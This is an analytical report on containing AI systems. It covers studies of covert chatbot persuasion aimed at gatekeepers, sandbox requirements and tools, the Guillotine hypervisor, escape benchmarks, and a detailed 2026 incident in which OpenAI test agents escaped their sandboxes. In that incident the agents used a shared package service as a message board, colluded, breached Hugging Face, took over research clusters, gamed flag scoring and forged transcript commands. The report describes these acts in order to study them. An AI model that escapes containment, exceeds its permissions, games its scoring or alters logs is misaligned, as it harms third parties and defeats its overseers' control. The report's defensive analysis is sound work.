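A contained AI might try to win its release covertly, by slanting its answers for weeks until release seemed like the gatekeeper's own idea. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something similar on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

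Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. In terms of a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, Velez and colleagues put the effect of the covert argument at 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and that of the open conversation at 21 points.

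One reason was that four in ten people in the covert group never received an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features that steered conversations towards economics. But this explains only part of the gap, since the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still just 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group.

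A gatekeeper would give an AI far more opportunities to persuade, because the job is to talk to it. In a side experiment closer to that situation, the same study paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably. Opinions in that group moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week experiment on basic income, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. Covert persuasion was considerably stronger when people had to discuss the subject, though still weaker than open argument.

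People in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it, but the differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Researchers can detect a difference that small by averaging many people's answers, but a single gatekeeper could not rely on such a faint impression. Velez and colleagues put more trust in outside audits, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes, and auditors can ask it the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers.

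### Making the gatekeeper harder to persuade

The remedy with the best evidence is to limit the length and speed of the AI's messages. In the policy experiments, the AI systems averaged 294 words a message and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and compared it with debaters who had returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. Coaching had already cut the AI's lead to 4.1 points, and the restriction eliminated that remaining lead.

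The limit reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a well-coached champion debater, but it still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number correlated closely with how far opinions moved. If the claims themselves persuade people, a restricted AI might make up the difference over three conversations, and a gatekeeper would need to limit how much the AI says in total as well as how fast it says it. The one-bit answers that Yampolskiy proposed would let an AI say much less than 50-word messages do, but these experiments did not test them.

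Yudkowsky had already suggested adding gatekeepers. In some of his proposed games, the AI has to persuade a majority of a committee, or all of it. In another, it can talk to members secretly, and they decide whether to report the conversation. He told readers to run these variants themselves because he lacked the time. Players have since proposed adding a gatekeeper who only reads the transcripts and whom the AI does not know about.

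Whether a committee of gatekeepers is safer than a single one depends on whether any member can release the AI alone. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any given gatekeeper, and there are three of them, each deciding independently. If all three must agree, it gets out 0.1% of the time. If any of them can open the box alone, it gets out 27% of the time, which is worse than with one gatekeeper. This is a reason to make it impossible for one person to release the system, for instance by requiring several people's keys. A rule that members should act together is weaker, because the AI needs to persuade only one of them to break it.

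Like Turchin's layers, real gatekeepers may share a weakness, since one good argument could work on all of them and they may persuade each other. A varied committee might not solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 groups defined by age, politics, personality and other traits.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* instead proposes recruiting people whose training or temperament makes them hard to persuade, such as prison guards or spies. They might be less likely to release the AI. But gatekeepers also have to judge the AI's answers, and someone who ignores every argument will be poor at telling a sound drug design from a dangerous one. A company could give the two jobs to different people, and keep the person who can release the AI out of the conversation altogether.

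Training may help ordinary people as well. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Reed Orchinik and David Rand in which a brief lesson about AI gave people some protection against political persuasion by it. It is unclear whether such a lesson would hold up against weeks of contact. LessWrong Wiki lists periodic resets of the AI's memory as a precaution, which would at least stop a system from accumulating knowledge of its gatekeeper's weaknesses. There is little evidence, though, that familiarity makes people easier to persuade. In the eight-week study, the covert effect looked larger among users who had trusted the chatbot beforehand, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

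### Gatekeepers of systems that are already connected

These experiments assume that the AI is kept in a box and that a person guards it. By 2023, according to *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, boxing had fallen out of favour, partly because leading companies seemed willing to release undertested systems to the public anyway. An AI that millions of people can reach through the internet does not need to persuade a guard to release it. The models that got out of test environments in 2026 also did so without persuading anyone.

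People still make decisions like the gatekeeper's, however. Someone at a company decides whether a new model is safe enough to release and which systems it may reach, and users decide whether an agent may run a command, often by habit and without any persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence its auditors. Those auditors may number in the dozens and have test results, which makes them harder to persuade than one person in a chat room. But they are under pressure to approve a product, unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers. If they rely on the model to explain its behaviour or help write the safety report, they are reading the output of the system they are supposed to judge, as an oracle's gatekeeper would.

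## What has been built and how well it holds

Unlike a gatekeeper, a technical barrier works without anyone judging the AI's arguments. Babcock and colleagues drew up requirements for one in 2016, years before anyone had a system that needed it. They illustrated the danger of testing with a hypothetical AI trained to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. It exploits bugs in the game, then in the software that runs the game, and eventually runs its own code on a server, still in pursuit of a higher score. Developers would want to test such a system before trusting it, but it could escape during the test.

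Their test environment had to meet six requirements:

1. It blocks every input and output that the developers did not intend, including radio interference and old data left on a disk.
2. It protects logs and debugging information, so that the AI can neither alter them nor notice them.
3. It supports reliable tripwires, automatic checks that halt the AI or alert its developers when something looks wrong. The AI cannot remove them or study them in detail.
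4. It makes runs reproducible, so that the same AI with the same inputs behaves the same way again.
5. It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
6. It keeps tests that run at the same time from passing information to each other.

No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. An air gap would not have been enough, because it does not protect test records or hardware. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy looked for existing products to build on. In the previous two years, critical flaws had been found in every major sandbox and virtual machine they examined. They advised layering different kinds of products so that one flaw would not compromise the whole system, and publishing the code and instructions so that other teams could easily use the result.

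### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

The toolkit UK AISI released in August 2025 comes closest to that prototype. It extends Inspect, the institute's free software for testing AI models. In a typical test, Inspect creates a sandbox, copies in the task's files, runs the model's commands there, scores the work, and then deletes the sandbox.

UK AISI supplied three ways of making the sandbox. Docker runs containers and suits tests that need a few of them on one machine. Kubernetes manages containers across many machines and starts or stops them as demand changes. Proxmox runs virtual machines, and UK AISI recommends it for high-risk tests. A written protocol helps teams choose. The technical leads and the senior person responsible for a test decide case by case.

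UK AISI built the toolkit mainly with accidents in mind, but has since added warnings about hostile models. The November 2026 version of its manual, *Sandboxing*, tells users not to rely on the restricted account an agent starts with, because a capable model may gain full control inside its container.

By default, a container has no network access, and Inspect does not let an agent write to the host machine's files, since the agent could use that access to loosen the restrictions on later tests. But if a team writes its own configuration, it replaces the default one completely, and Docker then allows outgoing internet connections unless the team blocks them again. The sandbox also restricts only the work that a tool sends into it, while the rest of the tool's code runs outside and may have internet access. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to work, but users are responsible for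 installing security updates.

Babcock and colleagues feared that researchers would find a secure system unusable, or would break something critical to get around its limits. Inspect has done well on usability. UK AISI reported in June 2026 that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had given up its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because of the sandboxes. More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code. The Kubernetes part is harder to transfer. UK AISI's *inspect k8s sandbox* describes it as a useful example that other organisations may have to adapt, because the developers designed it around the institute's own infrastructure.

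### How much of the checklist current tools meet

Current tools do best on secure resets and on keeping tests apart. Inspect gives every test its own sandbox and normally deletes it afterwards, although an interruption can leave it behind. Resets have also become much faster. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes DeltaBox, a system that returns a sandbox to an earlier state in under ten milliseconds by saving only what has changed. But this kind of reset restores only the sandbox, so it can't take back an email that an agent has sent. Babcock and colleagues also worried about firmware, the software built into a computer's parts, because changes there can survive the deletion of everything else. Tests in separate containers on one machine still share its processor, so they could in principle signal to each other through changes in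 speed, as in Lampson's covert channel.

Inspect protects its records fairly well because it keeps them outside the sandbox, though UK AISI warns that agents may one day attack Inspect's own code from inside it. If a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, the standard sandboxes keep only the end of it and report success, so an evaluator may not notice that the beginning is missing. The records also cover only what the agent did, not the AI's real computation, which Babcock and colleagues wanted debugging tools to show.

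Sandboxes only partly close unintended channels. Blocking the network stops the most obvious, but an agent can still learn a lot from inside the sandbox. For UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no outside access and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. It identified the institute by name, inferred an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information another way.

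OpenClaw had been told to look, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would try this unprompted. But OpenClaw worked out that it was being tested, which shows how hard it is to hide a test from an agent. UK AISI points out that removing more clues may not help, because an unusually empty environment is itself a clue. Babcock and colleagues had advised developers to keep computer security books, and manuals for the software around the AI, out of its reach, but today's models learn from public text that includes plenty of both. Babcock and colleagues also recommended publishing the sandbox's code, which gives models more such material to learn from.

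Tripwires exist, but nobody has shown that they are reliable. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues recommend canaries, which are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one turns up in an agent's work, evaluators know that the agent reached somewhere forbidden and can discard its score. Canaries take little effort to add, but they catch an agent only if it repeats what it found. Other tripwires compare an agent's actions with a record of normal behaviour. Agent-Sentry, one that Rashidi reviews, stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections in its authors' tests and let through 95.1% of harmless runs. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would get about 490 daily false alarms. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to raise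 false alarms.

Reproducibility is the requirement that current tools clearly fail to meet. Language models choose their words partly at random, and an agent's early choices affect everything it does later, so two runs of the same test can end very differently. Evaluators can at least keep the environment constant by specifying an exact version of each piece of software, though Inspect's default set-up uses a version label that the publisher can reassign to newer software. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running each test many times and reporting the worst result and the spread as well as the average. Repeated runs can measure how often something happens, but they don't help an engineer who needs to replay one strange event to find its cause.

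### The debt to cloud security

Nearly all the isolation in these tools comes from ordinary cloud computing. Companies that rent out computers have to run strangers' programs side by side, so they had invested in isolating those programs long before anyone sold AI agents. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a newer system built specifically for agents, can use gVisor, a substitute kernel that Google wrote to run untrusted programs.

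Babcock and colleagues had recommended this kind of borrowing because they thought it premature to write another sandbox from scratch. Engineers who had never read their papers would probably have chosen the same tools. Babcock's group classed these tools as light containment, which takes developers about as much effort as adopting a software library. They expected light measures to reduce the risk of escape by weaker systems but doubted that they would hold a superintelligence.

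AI researchers contributed the parts that cloud companies had little reason to build. They worked out how to keep the model outside the sandbox and pass in only its commands, how to match the strength of the isolation to the danger of each test, and how to measure whether an agent can escape.

In 2017 Babcock and colleagues expected two technical obstacles to sandboxing advanced AI, which would need many connected machines and graphics processors whose drivers require deep access to the computer. Kubernetes can now manage sandboxes across many machines, but graphics processors remain a problem. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* can run jobs on them under gVisor, but does not protect against every flaw in Nvidia's drivers. Evaluators mostly avoid this problem by running only the agent's commands in the sandbox and the model elsewhere. A team that distrusted the model itself would have to isolate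 the model's computing too.

### Guillotine

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose Guillotine, a hypervisor that would hold the whole model, as early writers on AI boxes imagined. A hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines and controls their use of the hardware. Mickens and colleagues assume that the trained model may be actively malicious, study its enclosure for ways out, and try to improve itself without limit.

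Guillotine's design has four layers, starting with the hardware. An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises, and those programs can learn about it from the traces it leaves there. Guillotine needs new chips with two separate sets of cores (the units that carry out instructions), one for the model and one for the hypervisor. No wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can pause the model, read and change its memory, stop it from creating new code, or cut its power.

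The software layer handles the model's requests to use a network, a disk or a graphics processor. The model writes each request in a shared area of memory and alerts the hypervisor, which examines the request, carries it out if it is reasonable, and puts the result in the shared area. The model never accesses a device directly, and the hypervisor can log everything for a separate program that looks for misbehaviour. The hypervisor also warns any computer it contacts that the connection involves a potentially dangerous AI, and it refuses to connect to another Guillotine hypervisor so that models can't work together to improve each other.

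The physical layer lets people cut the model off, with six levels of isolation. The mildest is normal operation, and stricter ones restrict the model's connections, sever them, or power everything down. At the two most extreme levels, operators damage the cables so that they need replacing, or destroy the hardware by fire, flood or electromagnetic pulse. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the machine shuts down automatically.

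Seven administrators control the level. Any three can tighten it, but relaxing it takes five. An AI would therefore need five of them on its side to gain more freedom or to stop the others from shutting it down. If it had an independent 10% chance of persuading each one, it would win over at least five about one time in 5,700.

In the last layer, governments would legally require the most dangerous models to run on such machines, and inspectors would check the equipment in person.

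So far Guillotine is only a design. Mickens and colleagues report no prototype and no measurement of how much the checking would slow a model down, though they accept that it would raise running costs. Babcock and colleagues classed specialised hardware as medium containment, which they thought responsible developers might adopt if costs stayed within the same order of magnitude. Nobody knows whether Guillotine would meet that condition. The Guillotine paper also describes ordinary processor cores in the most detail, although graphics processors do most of a model's computing.

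The most serious gap in Guillotine is the misbehaviour detector. The design relies on this detector but doesn't specify how it works, so a model that fooled it could stay in normal operation, with whatever network access that allows, until an administrator noticed. Babcock and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2017, when they thought researchers could design tripwires for how a program runs but not yet for what an AI is thinking. Guillotine would give a detector full access to the model's memory, which should make detection easier, but the detector still has to be written.

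### Proving that a barrier works

Mickens and colleagues also call for formal verification of the hypervisor's software. To verify a program, engineers write a precise specification of what it must do, then a mathematical proof that the code always meets it. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

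The most useful theorem to prove about a barrier is that a program in one compartment cannot read or change another compartment's memory except through approved channels. It holds for any program, however capable or hostile, so the impossibility result of Alfonseca and colleagues does not apply.

However, the theorem is about a mathematical model of the machine, and its assumptions can fail. If the specification leaves out timing, a program can still leak information through the timing of its actions. The proof no longer applies if the chip malfunctions, and Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that some computations can cause hardware faults. A proof also cannot correct the operators' choices, such as connecting an agent to the internet.

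Until recently, formal verification took too much labor to be practical for most software. The standard example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. Its 8,700 lines of code required a 200,000-line proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Each person therefore verified about two lines of code per working day.

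AI has begun to cut the cost of verification. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at Galois, a firm that specialises in verification, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person to direct it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models unusually well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. If AI makes verification vastly cheaper, he expects engineers to be able to verify much more software.

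Even a proof that is easy to produce covers only the property its author chose. It might show, for example, that a small library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs below a set size, without covering any other kind of fault. Verifying a whole sandbox would take far more work. An ordinary container depends on the Linux kernel, which has more than thirty million lines of code and, at seL4's ratio of proof to code, would need roughly 700 million lines of proof. A small hypervisor with few functions, like the one Mickens and colleagues want, is a more realistic candidate. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* predicts that AI will let verification scale until security no longer depends on fixing each new flaw before attackers use it, though Galois has a commercial interest in that outcome.

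An AI doesn't have to be honest for people to trust its proofs about its own enclosure, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. But the checker can't verify that the specification covers everything people care about, so people still have to write the specification, or at least read it closely.

### Testing sandboxes against agents

Most teams use unverified software, and the best evidence of how well it holds comes from attacks. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues suggested mock trials in which a security expert would take the AI's place and try to get out. Evaluators can now have the AI itself try to escape. In SandboxEscapeBench, which UK AISI introduced in March 2026, every successful escape relied on a weakness that was already public. In August 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking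 skills. Schneier (2026) endorses that conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

The two tests used different barriers, so they don't establish a trend, but they point to different remedies. Teams can deal with public weaknesses by installing updates promptly and checking their settings. In July 2026, UK AISI described using leading models to look for configuration mistakes on its own research platform. Off-the-shelf virtual machines have a deeper problem because they contain too much software that an agent could attack, including features a test may never need. The remedy is to remove as much of it as possible. The August finding also makes it more important to know how much hardening is enough for the virtual machine around UK AISI's own escape tests.

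The outer barrier matters because, as Abdelnabi and colleagues argue, a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. If evaluators ask an agent to find a flaw in a well-vetted encryption library on an average Linux machine, breaking out of the container may be easier than finding the flaw. If the agent gets the answers that way, its score doesn't measure its ability to analyse the library. The researchers cite an audit in which agents cheated on every task in some widely used programming benchmarks.

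To test a sandbox, evaluators need a stronger one around it. They can test a container inside a virtual machine, for example, but they can't test their strongest barrier this way because they have nothing stronger to put around it. They could disconnect the whole setup from every network, but then they wouldn't be testing the barrier as people use it.

A failed escape is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it too little computing time. It may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent has spent a set budget, such as $10,000 of computing, without breaking it. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee security. Evaluators would also need to repeat the test often, since a better model next year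 may be able to break the same environment for $1,000.

### Repeated attempts and shared weaknesses

Turchin's reason for limiting the use of a powerful AI applies to sandboxes too, because even a very small chance of escape adds up over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one escape in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, that chance is about 7% after 70,000 attempts and 63% after a million.

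If a sandbox holds in all of N independent trials, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. To support a claim of one failure per million attempts, they would need about three million trials without an escape. After 300 such trials, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 700 escapes in 70,000 attempts.

Layers appear to offer a way around this. If two layers each fail in one attempt in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail in one attempt in a million. Evaluators would then need only about 3,000 trials of each layer to support that figure. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a seven-layer design for containing agents and calls each layer independent, so that if one fails, the others catch the failure.

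The chance of an escape rises sharply if the layers share a weakness. Suppose one in a hundred failures of the first layer has a cause that also defeats the second, such as an error in a configuration file that both use. Both layers fail together about 11 times in a million, and the chance of at least one escape in 70,000 attempts rises from 7% to 54%. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance is 99.9%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each layer would still fail only one time in a thousand.

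Combining different kinds of product, as Babcock and colleagues advise, reduces this risk. Two containers on one machine share a kernel, while a container and the virtual machine around it do not. Shared human error is harder to avoid because the same few engineers may configure every layer.

Escape attempts may not be independent either. If a sandbox has no flaw that a given model can find, a million attempts by that model are as safe as one. But if one copy finds a flaw, other copies probably will too.

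### A divided field

Rashidi's July 2026 review covers 39 papers on the security of AI agents' working environments, most of them from 2025 and 2026. It sorts them into 17 categories, and papers in different categories rarely cite one another. Five papers concern isolation and six concern permissions, but none tests both defences against the same attacks. Without such a test, a company can't learn from this research how much the two overlap, or whether good permissions make a strong sandbox less necessary.

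Researchers also seldom test their defences against failures that others have already found. One study in the review examined 1,709 forbidden-command lists that developers had published, and found ways around 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of evasion. None of the papers proposing isolation or permission systems repeated its own tests with those evasions, although Rashidi notes that doing so would require no new infrastructure. All the permission systems also rely on their rules containing no mistakes.

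Another study measured how often agents took harmless actions nobody had asked for. Claude Code never did so when its instructions stated what it was authorised to do, but did in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. A permission system might not catch such actions, because the agent may already have permission to take them.

Rashidi acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive. Eight of his categories contain a single paper, and a missing citation is only indirect evidence that researchers are ignoring each other's work. Guillotine fits the pattern he describes, though it is not among his five isolation papers, perhaps because it encloses the model rather than an agent's actions. Mickens and colleagues believed it was the first paper to work out AI confinement in detail at the level of computer systems. They cited Yampolskiy's earlier work on the subject, but not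 the requirements he published with Babcock and Kramár nine years before, which called for tripwires, protected records and secure hardware.

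## Failures of containment at AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked their sandboxes during a test of hacking skill that was not meant to test the sandboxes. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI used the results to decide which safeguards a model needed, so it switched off the filters its products use to block hacking. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

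### A service that many sandboxes shared

Each sandbox gave an agent a working computer isolated from the internet and from OpenAI's own systems. Agents often needed extra software, so OpenAI ran an internal package service that downloaded it and passed it to the sandboxes. OpenAI said in its technical report of August 26 that this arrangement reduced direct contact with the internet and made the system more reliable.

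The service could reach both the internet and the sandboxes, and many sandboxes used the same login for it. An agent that found a flaw in the service therefore had a way out, and so did every other agent that learned of the flaw. Agents could also leave files on the service where others would find them, although OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. The sandboxes had several layers of protection, but a flaw in this one service could let an agent bypass them all.

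### What one team saw in May

The first signs appeared during ordinary training on May 8, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet using online documents it had no way to open. The agent tried to reach the documents through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, agents were using the service to reach the internet.

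Around that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but training continued. On June 26 agents took administrator control of the package service, and the next day a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the alert to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. They advised that the test could continue.

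The agents kept control until July 4, when their traffic crashed the service. Responders investigated on July 5, found signs of an administrator-level takeover, and took the service offline. They withdrew the shared login, blocked the flaw they had identified, and reported it to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service incidentally removed the message board. Testing resumed on July 7.

The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Almost six weeks earlier, their colleagues had seen that the agents were communicating and could get online. On-call staff had identified the board again on June 27. But the people who handled the restart thought the problem was a flaw in one piece of software, for which a patch is a sensible remedy.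 A patch does little to stop agents that have spent weeks searching for ways around their restrictions, because they will look for another flaw. OpenAI has not explained why the earlier observations didn't reach the people who needed them, and it was still reviewing the matter in August.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The delay also did harm because the internal model was in training during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available, which gave it the chance to learn to use both before the July test.

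### The breach of Hugging Face

By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt the message board by a different method. OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked at least one agent that tried to connect directly, but the package service again gave it another route.

Agents then looked for material about ExploitGym on other companies' systems. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had left publicly exposed, and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13 agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They gained administrator-level access to several parts of the company's computing system less than 13 hours after first getting in.

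Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, which did not yet know that the agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. The agents had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's own research systems, where a security tool detected unusual account activity on July 19. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched the ones it had lost. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

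The intrusion into Hugging Face therefore set off no alarm at OpenAI. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to connect them to the intrusion. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin shutting down the test runs until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters (groups of connected computers).

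The known damage was limited. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously while it mapped out what it could do.

### Why the agents did not stop

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents probed their surroundings for such openings more often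 as the run went on. The explanation is strong because OpenAI found individual cases in which training had rewarded this kind of reward hacking, though the increase alone would not prove that the rewards caused it.

The tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of this difference may arise because agents stuck on a hard task keep working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents which did more reasoning were more likely to find the board. The company had also given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, to measure the most they could do.

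ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's models had failed a smaller share than that. The two figures can both be correct if the models obtained some flags by other means. OpenAI's scoring would not have caught this, because it did not check how an agent obtained its flag.

The agents inferred from the published description of the test that it checked whether flags were legitimate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of finding each other. It also found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their flags look legitimate. OpenAI had first described the models as searching for solutions to the test. In August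 it agreed that many agents already had correct flags, and added that their efforts did not improve their scores.

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Those who joined often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent held back because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks they extended this cooperation to unapproved channels. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined.

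A sandbox that limits each agent separately is much weaker if the agents can pool what they find. Agents used the message board to share working escape methods across sandboxes, so an agent that could never have escaped by itself could do so by following the instructions. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed keeping simultaneous tests separate as one of their requirements.

### Safeguards that were not running

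OpenAI already had software that flags signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before acting. The company used it on many training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring system in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

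That is probably true, but hindsight may make the result look better than it should. The calculation is for the August system, and OpenAI had tuned its monitors during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27 the staff on call received one, understood much of what was happening and let the test continue.

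After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. It found that the software and standing instructions ChatGPT uses in production could reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI's technical report gives a similar figure for its coding product but calls those experiments preliminary. In the runs OpenAI examined, a separate model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

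When many agents run at once, cutting each agent's chance of escape a hundredfold reduces the chance of a breach by less than a hundredfold. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of breaking out, at least one escape would be practically certain. At 0.01% each, the chance would still be 63%. If the agents share a message board, one escape may be enough to cause a wider breach.

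OpenAI had a good reason to run the test without some of these protections, since filters that block hacking would also have blocked the test. That reason does not apply to standing instructions to stay within bounds, which might lower a model's score a little but do not stop it from attacking its assigned target. The company could also have monitored the test without interfering with it.

### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

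Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did the main independent check. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and were not paid. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, 1.2 million entries from the message board, and computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

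OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope. It agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and restricted the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the signs in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how well it had responded, or whether its remedies would work. They could not run the internal model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They state that, apart from cases they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

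The investigation therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July. It does not test OpenAI's claims that monitoring would have given a day's warning and that production safeguards would have cut the risk a hundredfold. Those claims matter most for containment, and OpenAI is the only source for them.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors, found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

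Agents had also developed a way to make the transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such substitutions. The substitutions that investigators found were all small, obvious trials, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot. However, OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records. Until OpenAI explains the difference, outsiders cannot be sure that its logs met the old requirement that a contained AI be unable to alter them.

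Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues, who had seen the instructions, report that OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail otherwise. The agents therefore had a clear rule, but outsiders cannot check whether anything in the wording encouraged them to look beyond that flaw.

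### The August pause and the September escape

OpenAI first shut down ExploitGym and blocked outbound connections from its research sandboxes. It also removed the package service from them. On July 25 it stopped all use of the internal model. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that pause.

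OpenAI also paused training because it had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have hacking skills in the most dangerous category of its safety policy. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face case. She describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety.

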